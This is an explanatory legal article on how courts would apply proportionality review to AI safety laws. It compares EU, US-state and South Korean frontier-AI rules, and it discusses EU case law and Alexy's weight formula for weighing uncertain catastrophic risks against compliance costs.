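# Proportionality review of AI safety rules: how courts in the EU, the US and elsewhere would test them

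## What does proportionality review ask, and which AI rules could face it?

In proportionality review, a court decides whether a law or official decision restricts people's rights or freedoms more than its purpose justifies. The court checks that the measure has a legitimate aim, that it helps achieve that aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the burden is not excessive compared with the benefit. German judges developed this test, and courts in much of the world now apply it, including those in the European Union, Canada, Israel and South Africa. United States courts have no single test of this kind and instead choose among several levels of review, some of which overlap with it.

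The test matters for AI because governments have begun to put binding duties on the companies that build it. The EU, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois all adopted such laws between 2024 and 2026. A company that thinks a duty goes too far can ask a court to strike it down, and in most countries outside the US its argument would centre on proportionality.

### The four steps

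Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, describe the full test as a sequence that begins once someone shows that a government measure infringes a right. For a business, the right is usually the freedom to trade or to practise an occupation. Suppose, for example, that a country orders every developer of an AI system to file a weekly safety report with a regulator, and a small firm that sells a chess program challenges the order.

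The court first asks whether the constitution allows the government to pursue the measure's aim. Protecting the public from dangerous AI easily qualifies. Shielding the biggest developers from new competitors would not, but no government would give that as its reason, so few measures fail at this step.

The next step, suitability, requires the measure to contribute to its aim, though it need not solve the whole problem. Weekly reports from a company that builds very powerful models could alert a regulator to a danger, so the rule passes for that company. The chess firm has a better argument, because a report on its program would reveal no danger. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a legal definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that the regulation's objective gives no reason to regulate. Schuett traces the objection to such definitions to the principle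 of proportionality and gives game-playing programs as an example. A court might still find that the rule as a whole contributes to its aim, and consider the chess firm's complaint at the third step instead.

That step is necessity, and the weekly report fails it. The court looks for a less restrictive measure that would achieve the aim equally well, so a lighter rule that works less well does not count. The regulator would say that quarterly reports are weaker because a danger can arise between them. The chess firm could answer by pointing to California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Separately, developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within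 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If 15 days seems too long, a legislature can shorten the period to 72 hours, as New York and Illinois did. Routine information then arrives more slowly than under weekly reporting, but urgent information arrives sooner, and the chess firm files nothing. Unless the regulator can name a danger that only the weekly reports would expose, the rule is disproportionate and the court need not go further.

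The government can get around this by describing its aim as knowing the condition of every AI system every week, because then no milder rule will achieve that aim as well. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, the German scholar Peter Lerche warned in 1961 that any measure can look necessary if the state defines its purpose broadly enough. This is one reason for the fourth step, balancing, in which the court weighs the benefit of the measure against the harm to the right.

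A made-up example shows what balancing adds. If 10,000 developers each spend 20 hours on a weekly report, the rule takes up 10.4 million hours of work a year. If only ten of them build models that could cause a catastrophe, their reports account for 10,400 of those hours, and the other 99.9 percent of the work adds almost no safety. The same duty would be much more likely to survive review if it applied only to those ten companies. Each would spend 1,040 hours a year, which is a small burden compared with a risk of mass death, provided the court accepts that the risk is real and that the reports reduce it.

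Balancing is also the step that lawyers dispute most. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou point out in *Balancing Competences* (2021) that the values on the two sides usually have no common measure. Stone Sweet and Mathews add that searching for milder measures and weighing values openly turn judges into lawmakers. Some critics fear that judges will defer to governments and let rights be outweighed, while others fear that judges will take over policy. The case for keeping the step goes back to the German jurist Rupprecht Krauss, who argued in 1953 that if necessity were the only check, a trivial public interest could justify a severe restriction as long as nothing milder would serve it. The EU's Court of Justice, however, leaves out explicit balancing in most cases, Petersen and Chatziathanasiou find, and it usually gives EU lawmakers wide discretion at every step.

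### From police orders to constitutions

The test began as a limit on the police. Prussia's legal code of 1794 made them responsible for taking the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, and the Prussian Higher Administrative Court, which opened in 1875, came to read "necessary" as a restriction. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe two of its cases from 1886. In one, the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of a property for public safety. The court held that lighting the post after dark was enough. In the other, the police had closed a shop because its owner distributed brandy without a licence. The court held that they could not close the whole shop when only the brandy was unlawful. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later summed up the idea by saying that the police should not fire cannons at sparrows.

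According to Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, the Prussian judges also used the test to detect hidden aims. If a measure did not serve its stated aim, the judges took this as a sign that the police had a different one.

Both uses reappear in the case that brought the test into German constitutional law. A Bavarian statute allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the public interest called for it and the pharmacy could support itself without doing too much economic damage to neighbouring pharmacies. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 7, 377 Apotheken-decision* (1958) sorted restrictions on work by severity. A rule about how people practise an occupation needs only sensible reasons based on the common good. A training requirement must be proportionate to the proper practice of the occupation. A condition that applicants cannot influence, such as the finances of the pharmacy next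 door, can be justified only by "provable or highly probable" severe dangers to a paramount public interest. A legislature may move to a more severe kind of restriction only if it can show that the milder kind would very probably not work.

The Bavarian rule failed on necessity because less restrictive alternatives existed. The judges also suspected that it protected established pharmacists from competition, and Petersen and Chatziathanasiou argue that this suspicion led them to review the rule so strictly. On the German court's reasoning, requiring AI developers to hold a licence needs far stronger proof than requiring them to publish safety information, because a licence determines whether they may work at all rather than how they work.

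In 1965 the German court held that proportionality had constitutional rank, and in 1968 it extended the principle to everything the state does. Courts elsewhere followed, mostly by choice. Canada's Supreme Court adopted the test in 1986 in the Oakes case, which concerned a statute that presumed anyone possessing drugs was dealing in them unless they could show otherwise. The court thought it irrational to infer dealing from a very small quantity, so the statute failed the suitability step. After 1989 almost every constitutional court in Central and Eastern Europe adopted the German model. In EU law the test dates from the 1950s, and Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union now forbids the Union to go beyond what its objectives require.

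### A law, a decision and a design

The chess firm challenged a law, so if it wins, weekly reports end for everyone. A court can also uphold a law but find fault with one decision made under it. In 1965 the German court heard the case of a 75-year-old retired admiral, detained before trial on a murder charge that arose from an order in the Second World War. German law allowed pretrial detention, but the lower court had violated the admiral's rights because it never asked whether detention was proportionate in his case. Stone Sweet and Mathews note that judges may therefore go through the steps twice, once for the statute and once for an official's decision under it. A court could likewise find that an AI regulator's power to fine is valid but that a very large fine for one late report is excessive.

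"Proportionate" is also used to praise the way a legislature has designed a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the EU AI Act as following a "risk-based approach" with four categories. The Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as systems for border control, and it obliges the providers of chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. It places no obligations on other systems, which were estimated to be 85 percent of all AI systems when the Commission prepared the proposal. Such a design may help in court, because a law that already spares harmless systems gives a challenger less room to suggest a milder alternative. But the law could still be disproportionate, because the drafters may have put a use in the wrong category or given a category heavier duties than its risk warrants.

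California's legislators made similar choices, though they had no four-step test to satisfy. They wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave developers with revenue under $500 million a lighter reporting duty, according to an analysis for a State Assembly committee.

### The AI rules compared

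Most of the laws in the table below decide whom they cover at least partly by how much arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. This total is the model's training compute, and it is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for fractions. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models.

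The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count integer operations too. California and Illinois also count later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. These laws call a model above the threshold a "frontier model", a term that otherwise means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
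|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: risk tiers | Use of the system | Bans on some practices; risk management, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems; disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes | Bans: 2 February 2025. Transparency: 2 August 2026. High-risk: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Banned practices: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Most other breaches: €15 million or 3%. The higher figure generally applies |
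| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Any general-purpose model; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic risk also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days; large developers publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
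| New York RAISE Act | Similar compute and revenue lines | Registration; published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same compute and revenue lines as California | California's duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a yearly disclosure statement and undergo a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
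| South Korea AI Basic Act | Use in "high-impact" fields; generative AI; compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Risk management and human oversight for high-impact uses; labels for generated content; safety measures for the largest models | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the EU Act's dates for high-risk systems to those in the table (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Older guides give the earlier dates.

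The three American laws have much in common. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of the core duties in Illinois to the other two laws, and American Legal Blogger (2026) describes the triggers in all three states as similar. New York's duties, start date and penalty are as given in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents. This is broader than the description by the law firm Akerman, which says the law applies only to large developers and reaches perhaps a dozen companies. The million-dollar penalties do apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties but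 don't face these penalties, and the same is true in California.

Commentators also disagree about when the Illinois duties begin. American Legal Blogger says transparency reports start in 2028, along with the audits. The Act postpones only the safety framework and the audit, not the basic report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reads it the same way. Large developers must add summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, and those summaries may contain little before 2028.

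The audit sets Illinois apart from California and New York, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. If a court asked whether the audit was necessary, a developer would cite the other two states as proof that a milder rule exists. Illinois would reply that the milder rule does not achieve the aim equally well, because the state never checks whether developers keep their published promises.

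South Korea's law combines the European and American methods by basing some duties on use and others on compute. Its fines are far smaller than European or American ones, and the government has said it will impose none for at least the first year, so a challenger would have to base its case on the cost of compliance.

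## How strictly do EU courts review a law for proportionality?

EU courts usually uphold an economic law unless it is plainly unfit for its aim. Review becomes much stricter when a law seriously interferes with a right such as privacy. Even under the lenient standard, lawmakers have to show what they knew about a rule's effects when they adopted it. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled a rule because lawmakers could not show this. An AI developer that challenges a safety rule would probably face the lenient standard, so one of its more promising arguments would be that lawmakers had too little evidence of the rule's effects.

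### The treaty and the Charter

The proportionality requirement in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies to everything the Union does, whether or not a measure restricts a fundamental right. A protocol to the EU treaties adds that draft laws must keep the burden on businesses as small as possible and in proportion to the objective.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, provides a second basis for proportionality review. Under Article 52(1), a limit on a Charter right must be provided for by law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve either a general interest recognised by the Union or the need to protect other people's rights.

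An AI developer would invoke three of these rights. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, which any costly duty restricts. Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property, and a developer could argue that having to reveal how it trains or tests a model destroys the value of its trade secrets. Article 11 protects expression, and a developer might rely on it against a duty to publish a safety report.

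The freedom to conduct a business is the easiest of these to invoke, but it offers little protection. In Sky Österreich (2013), the CJEU held that authorities may limit it in many ways in the public interest. The Court upheld an EU rule that required broadcasters with exclusive rights to events such as football matches to let competitors show short extracts, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving access. The EU's General Court, which hears companies' cases first, also accepted limits on this freedom in Amazon v Commission (2025).

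### The lenient standard

The usual starting point is the CJEU's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), which lawyers call Fedesa after the animal-health industry group that brought the case. European lawmakers had banned the use of five hormones in livestock. The industry argued that nobody could enforce the ban and that it would create a black market. It also argued that informing and advising consumers would calm them with less burden, and that traders' losses outweighed any benefit.

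The CJEU set out the full proportionality test, including the duty to choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. It then held that because lawmakers had political responsibility for agriculture, it would strike down a farm law only if the law was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. None of the industry's arguments met that standard. Inspectors had other ways to enforce the ban, and lawmakers could reasonably believe that labels would not remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules. The court also held that the ban's aims were important enough to justify even substantial financial losses.

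The industry also argued that science had shown the hormones to be safe. The Court declined to examine this claim. National authorities disagreed about the danger, and that was enough to let lawmakers choose a ban.

Under this standard, a challenger needs to do more than identify a milder rule, because lawmakers need only have had reasonable grounds to think it would work less well. The weekly safety report requirement that fails a full necessity test might therefore pass this one, though lawmakers would still struggle to defend applying it to the firm that sells a chess program.

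The Court has since extended the standard well beyond agriculture. It applies wherever lawmakers make political, economic or social choices and must make complex assessments, which fairly describes AI regulation. In Vodafone (2010), four large mobile operators challenged an EU cap on what they could charge customers for calls made abroad. The EU had also capped the wholesale prices operators charged one another, so the dispute was about whether it needed the retail cap as well.

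According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), the average retail price of a roaming call was €1.15 a minute, more than five times the actual cost of the wholesale service. Lawmakers could reasonably think that a wholesale cap alone would not lower retail prices, because few people choose an operator for its roaming prices. The case for proportionality was stronger because the Commission had studied the alternatives exhaustively and the retail cap was temporary.

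A month later the Court upheld limits on a manganese fuel additive that its producer, Afton Chemical, had challenged, although the science on the additive's harm was uncertain. The Court relied partly on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established whether it exists or how large it is.

Philip Morris (2016) concerned a directive that banned menthol cigarettes and required health warnings on 65 percent of the front and back of each packet. Tobacco companies suggested milder measures, such as information campaigns, and the Court accepted that lawmakers could consider them less effective. The directive also banned certain claims on packets, even accurate ones. The Court agreed that this restricted the companies' freedom of expression but gave more weight to public health. An AI developer that relies on Article 11 could therefore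 lose if the court treats its speech as commercial and accepts that the danger is serious.

### When review becomes strict

Lawmakers fared much worse in the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. They had to store the records for six months to two years so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws implementing the directive.

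The CJEU said that lawmakers may have less discretion when a measure interferes with fundamental rights. How much less depends on the policy area, the right, the nature and seriousness of the interference, and its purpose. The directive affected the privacy and personal data of nearly everyone in Europe. The Court also thought that people might feel constantly watched, since nobody would tell them when the authorities used their records. It therefore reviewed the directive strictly and allowed only what was strictly necessary.

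The directive passed the suitability step, even though criminals could avoid it by communicating anonymously, but it failed on necessity. In Fedesa the importance of the aim had been enough to justify heavy losses, but here the Court found that the fight against terrorism and organised crime, though "of the utmost importance", did not make the measure necessary. The directive covered people with no link to crime and made no exception for those with a duty of professional secrecy. Authorities could look at the records without prior approval from a court or independent body. The minimum storage period was the same for every type of data, regardless of its usefulness. The Court declared the whole directive invalid.

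The case note *Privacy is more than just a seven letter word* places the judgment in a line of rights cases in which the Court reviewed laws rigorously, including Schecke (2010). In Schecke the Court struck down a duty to publish the names of EU farm subsidy recipients and the amounts they received, but only for individuals. Companies still had to accept publication, partly because the law already made them publish a good deal about themselves. A company's objection to publishing a safety report is weak for the same reason.

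A challenger might do better against a rule that affects the people who use AI. Suppose a safety law made AI companies store everyone's chatbot conversations for the authorities to search. It would closely resemble the 2006 directive, but it would also cover the content of messages. The Court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact because it did not give access to content, so the chatbot rule might fail before the judges reached proportionality. Lenient review is much more likely for a duty to test a model, because that duty mainly restricts the developer's commercial freedom.

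### The lorries that had to go home

In 2020 the EU adopted the Mobility Package, a set of road haulage laws. One rule required vehicles used for international transport to return every eight weeks to a base in the country where the haulier was established. Its official aim was to combat "letterbox" companies, which have an address in one country but do their real business elsewhere. Lithuania, Bulgaria, Romania, Cyprus, Hungary, Malta and Poland asked the CJEU to annul this rule and much of the rest of the package.

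Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added the eight-week rule to the Commission's draft law without an impact assessment, the EU's usual study of a proposal's likely effects. The Commission published a study of the rule only in February 2021, after its adoption.

In *Lithuania v Parliament and Council* (2024), the CJEU accepted that lawmakers have broad discretion over transport, but held that they must still be able to set out "clearly and unequivocally" the basic facts behind their choice. Parliament and the Council offered a long list of material, and the Court rejected all of it.

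| What Parliament and the Council relied on | Why the Court rejected it |
|---|---|
| The Commission's analysis of the haulage market | It described the market's problems but not the effects of this remedy |
| The Commission's analysis of other ways to stop letterbox companies, such as requiring a commercial contract in the home country | Those measures did not make lorries return |
| An assessment of a separate rule on drivers' trips home | Drivers can go home without the lorry |
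| A 2017 study and papers from two public hearings | They did not deal with the return of lorries |
| An industry letter estimating 80 to 135 million extra kilometres a year if lorries returned every three or four weeks | It did not explain the calculation |
| A study for the Polish haulage industry | It offered only a rough, preliminary estimate |
| Studies from the countries that brought the case | Parliament and the Council did not claim to have based the rule on them |

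Later figures suggest the judges were right to distrust the industry letter. Ellex's *Major win for Lithuanian carriers at the CJEU* cites a Commission estimate of up to 2.5 billion extra kilometres in 2023, about 18 times the letter's highest figure, even though the final rule required less frequent returns. Ellex, a law firm that represented Lithuania in the case, also puts the cost to Lithuanian hauliers at €620 million a year, but that number comes from a transport industry alliance.

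The Court did not decide whether the eight-week rule was disproportionate, because it had already found the evidence insufficient. Parliament and the Council could in principle adopt the same rule again after a proper study, but they would then have to explain why its benefits justified 2.5 billion kilometres of driving.

### Why the other rules survived

The Court rejected the rest of the challenge. The CJEU's *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024) lists the main rules the Court upheld. Drivers may not spend their long weekly rest in the cab, and employers must organise work so that drivers can go home every three or four weeks. Hauliers must install new driving-time recorders sooner than planned. Drivers on some foreign jobs are entitled to the pay and conditions of the country where they work.

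Most of these rules cost hauliers money, and they cost some companies more than others. The CJEU found that lawmakers could treat the harm to drivers' health from long periods away from home as more serious than the harm to those companies. The companies that suffered most had chosen to do most of their work far from their home country.

The CJEU also upheld a rule similar to the one it struck down. Hauliers may carry goods within a foreign country for a short period after an international delivery, a practice called cabotage. The package made them wait four days before using the same vehicle for cabotage in that country again. Parliament and the Council had added this rule late too, and nobody had assessed its final version. But the Commission had considered a waiting period before rejecting the idea, and it had studied the effects of cutting the period for cabotage from seven days to five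 or four. A shorter period, like a waiting period, interrupts cabotage more often, so the CJEU found that lawmakers had enough information.

The challengers cited their own figures. Romania cited a study predicting that the waiting period would reduce cabotage by up to 31 percent by 2035. Poland said the rule on drivers' trips home would cause 8.88 million return journeys a year. The Court replied to Poland that most drivers already went home at least every four weeks, as the Commission's assessment had shown. The final rule was also more flexible than the version the Commission had assessed.

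### When lawmakers can do without an impact assessment

The three EU institutions have agreed that the Commission will assess any proposal likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. In the Mobility Package case, the CJEU treated these assessments as evidence, which lawmakers must take into account but need not follow. Parliament and the Council may choose a more burdensome rule than the assessment recommends. They need not update the assessment when they amend a proposal, and they may use other sources, including public ones.

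EU lawmakers may sometimes pass a law without an impact assessment. In 2017 the EU tightened its firearms rules, partly in response to terrorist attacks. The Czech Republic challenged the new directive, and eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence* reports that it complained in particular about the missing impact assessment. The Court rejected the challenge (CJEU, *The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic*, 2019).

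The Mobility Package judgment restates that lawmakers may dispense with an assessment only if a particular situation requires it and they have enough information from elsewhere to judge whether the measure is proportionate. In the firearms case, the CJEU noted that lawmakers had an evaluation of the older directive, which had found that differences in how countries classified weapons disrupted the market.

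EU lawmakers might argue that AI develops too fast for them to assess every amendment. Under the Court's wording, urgency alone would not justify skipping an assessment, because lawmakers would also need sufficient information. Such information may be enough on its own. When the judges upheld the cabotage waiting period, they asked only whether lawmakers had known enough, not whether anything had prevented a new assessment.

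### What each side has to show

A challenger has to explain why a rule's disadvantages are out of proportion to its advantages. High compliance costs are rarely enough to defeat an ordinary economic law, since the Court accepts substantial losses for an important aim. The challenger needs to show an obvious error, for example that the rule cannot contribute to its aim or that lawmakers had no reasonable ground for rejecting a milder rule. If the challenger can show a serious interference with privacy or a similarly important right, the legislature may have to limit the rule to what is strictly necessary.

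The legislature must show which facts it considered when it adopted the rule and how they bear on that rule. Suppose the Commission proposed quarterly safety reports for AI developers and Parliament changed them to weekly ones. If the Commission had studied how many hours a report takes and what dangers it might reveal, lawmakers could use those figures to judge a weekly duty, much as they could with the waiting period. If the Commission had studied only a public register of developers, lawmakers would have no information about how much work weekly reports require. Even a thorough account of the dangers of AI would not supply that information, and the chess firm could win without proving that the reports were a bad idea.

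## How can a court weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a certain cost?

A developer can usually prove what a safety rule costs by showing salaries, invoices and months of delay. The government must justify the rule by pointing to a disaster that has not happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Judges have faced this imbalance in cases about antibiotics, pesticides and drugs. They required more than speculation, but not proof that the harm would occur. A government that imposes a heavy burden will probably need better evidence than one that only requires a report.

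### The missing number

Suppose a duty costs €5 million a year and would prevent an accident that does €100 billion of damage. If the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is €10 million a year, twice the cost of the duty. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is €1 million a year, a fifth of the cost. The expected harm equals the cost when the chance is 1 in 20,000.

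A court cannot learn from experience which figure is right. Ten years without an accident are compatible with any yearly chance from zero to about 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level that scientists commonly use, so the expected harm could be anything from nothing to €26 billion a year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that many of the most serious AI risks, such as someone using AI to make a bioweapon, are too rare or too new to measure. A statistician who counts only past events would put their probability at zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives would put it above zero.

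The answer also depends on how the risk is measured. If a chatbot had a one in a trillion chance of causing a disaster in each conversation and held a billion conversations a day, it would have about a 31 percent chance of causing at least one disaster a year. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies which assess their own risks could choose the method that gives the lowest figure, or collect too little data to find any harm.

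Even with the right probability, the calculation would still assume that the duty removes the whole risk. If the duty removes only a tenth of it, the accident must have a yearly chance of at least 1 in 2,000 before the duty pays for itself. The calculation also treats one loss of €100 billion every 10,000 years as equal to a loss of €10 million every year. A society can absorb the yearly loss and learn from it, but it might never recover from the single large one. The calculation also ignores that the developer pays for the duty, while the victims of an accident may never have used its product.

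Because expected harm is an average, it can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act avoids this by considering severity before probability. The Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because of its effect on people's rights, however likely harm is in a particular case. Probability matters later, for example when a company argues that its system poses no significant risk in practice. A court that followed this order would take a possible catastrophe seriously before anyone had estimated its probability, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give weak evidence.

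### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has proposed a way to include the quality of the evidence. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, compares two values with this formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

For an AI rule, the top line describes the developer's freedom and the bottom line public safety. I₁ is how severely the rule restricts the developer, and I₂ is how severely safety would suffer without the rule. Each is scored 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. A is the general importance of each value, regardless of the case. R is the reliability of the evidence on each side, scored 1 if certain, ½ if plausible and ¼ if not evidently false. If W is above 1, the burden outweighs the benefit and the rule is disproportionate.

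The table gives W for a rule against a grave harm (I₂ = 4), assuming that the burden is certain and that both values have the same general importance.

| Burden on the developer | Evidence of harm certain | Plausible | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With the weakest evidence, a grave harm counts for 4 × ¼ = 1. A light but certain burden counts for 1 × 1 = 1, so they tie and the rule survives. A moderate burden counts for 2 × 1 = 2, so the rule fails. The government could save it by finding better evidence, since plausible evidence would produce a tie. It could also argue that human life matters more than commercial freedom. If life has a general importance of 4 and commercial freedom 2, the grave harm and the moderate burden tie even on the weakest evidence.

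Alexy's example of a light burden comes from a German tobacco case, in which the Federal Constitutional Court saw health warnings on packets as a minor restriction on producers. He adds that a total ban on tobacco would be a serious one. By that standard, a duty to publish a safety report looks light and a ban on training large models looks serious.

### Why the legislature wins a tie

Ties favour the government partly because of how lawyers define the last step of the test. As Borowski explains in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, a measure is disproportionate only if its burden outweighs its benefit, so the government does not have to show that the benefit is greater.

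Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, adds a democratic argument for letting elected lawmakers act on uncertain facts. If judges let them restrict a right only when the facts were certain, parliaments could hardly legislate on commerce, security or the environment, where facts are almost never certain. The uncertainty does, however, reduce the weight of the lawmakers' reasons.

Alexy's example is the German court's decision to uphold the criminal ban on cannabis, even though scientific knowledge could not settle whether the drug's danger was great or small. Alexy treats the ban as a moderate restriction and each view of the danger as plausible. If the danger is great, W is 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1 and the ban survives, but if it is small, W is 2 ÷ (1 × ½) = 4 and the ban fails. Since the two views were equally plausible, parliament could choose which to act on.

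A parliament that hears from AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe could make the same choice, provided the more worried researchers have a plausible case. But Alexy would not give its rule extra weight merely because elected lawmakers passed it, since that would let them override constitutional rights.

### Are the numbers too precise?

The tie depends on the scale. If a serious harm counted as 3 instead of 4, the weakest evidence would reduce it to ¾, and even a light burden would defeat the rule. Alexy prefers a scale that doubles because he thinks rights should become much harder to override as the interference grows more severe. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a serious harm weighs exactly twice as much as a moderate one.

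*On Apples and Oranges*, Alexy's reply to Niels Petersen, addresses whether the scale only ranks harms or also measures the distance between them. If it only ranks them, multiplying its values makes little sense, just as it makes little sense to halve a third place in a race. Alexy concedes much of this. He says the numbers only illustrate judgments that lawyers express in words. He thinks lawyers can often work with nine steps instead of three, but that the law cannot support a much finer scale.

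Another limitation of the formula is that R, which describes how well the evidence supports a claim, has only three values, while estimates of a disaster's probability can differ a thousandfold. A judge would probably call the harm grave whether its probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, although that difference decided the €5 million example.

Scholars have nevertheless tried to adapt the formula to the EU AI Act. One version assigns the Act's four risk categories the values 1, 2, 4 and 16, according to how much each restricts the purpose a system serves, and compares them with the importance of the rights at risk. It leaves out the reliability of the evidence for simplicity, so it helps little with a disputed catastrophe. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects on legal grounds to a related idea, a single index of a system's effects on all rights.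 Lawyers have to assess the harm to each right separately, and a combined score could hide a severe violation of one right behind small effects on the others.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) takes a qualitative approach. It treats each right as a default that stronger reasons can override, and it allows new evidence to reverse the result. For instance, police might justify facial recognition by its public safety benefits, then lose that justification when data show that the system discriminates. This seems closer to how judges work, and it suits a field where the evidence changes every few months.

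### How much evidence precaution requires

When the science is unsettled, EU judges turn to the precautionary principle; they do not calculate with Alexy's formula. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy, but the courts have extended it to public health. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses the principle, together with proportionality, to explain the controls the AI Act imposes before a system reaches the market.

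The leading case is Pfizer (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to speed up growth, and EU lawmakers feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. They withdrew the drug's authorisation, and Pfizer, which produced it, sued. The court upheld the ban even though scientists had not proved the link to resistance in humans, according to its press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

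The judges did require lawmakers to have at least a scientific assessment of how probable and serious the harm is before acting. The commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes the court's warning against measures founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". If a hypothesis were enough, a government could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm.

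The *Pfizer* judgment largely confirmed the approach in the European Commission's *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission wanted authorities to identify a possible harm and evaluate it scientifically, as completely as the data allow. They should then compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, and review the measure as knowledge improves. An AI rule with a fixed review date would fit this approach better than a permanent one.

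A later case concerned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. The Commission severely restricted three of them in 2013, and Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions in court (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*). Bayer lost and appealed, arguing that the Commission had rushed the review without a comprehensive risk assessment. In Bayer CropScience v Commission (2021), the Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment when the science is uncertain, and that the Commission did not have to wait for studies still under way. The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the substances still met the conditions for approval, and Bayer then had to show that they did.

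A government could not simply apply that last step to AI. A pesticide needs approval before anyone may sell it, and the producer must prove that it meets the legal conditions. The EU does not require such approval for a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could argue that the burden of proof stays with the authorities. The broader principle that authorities may act on incomplete but solid evidence is easier to apply to AI.

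### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. If uncertain danger is a reason to avoid an action, it is also a reason to avoid many regulations, because they create dangers too. A rule that delays an AI model might also delay a medicine the model would have helped to find, or leave software flaws open that it would have repaired. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers, especially vivid ones, and overlook others.

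The objection is strong against a principle that compels governments to stop anything that might be dangerous, but the EU version permits action without generally requiring it. The Commission's comparison of acting with not acting is also meant to include the dangers that regulation creates. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a stricter check, under which a precaution must not itself fail the standard that justified it. If plausible evidence of an AI catastrophe is enough to support a rule, plausible evidence that the rule would cause deaths must count against it. Judges could apply this check without estimating probabilities.

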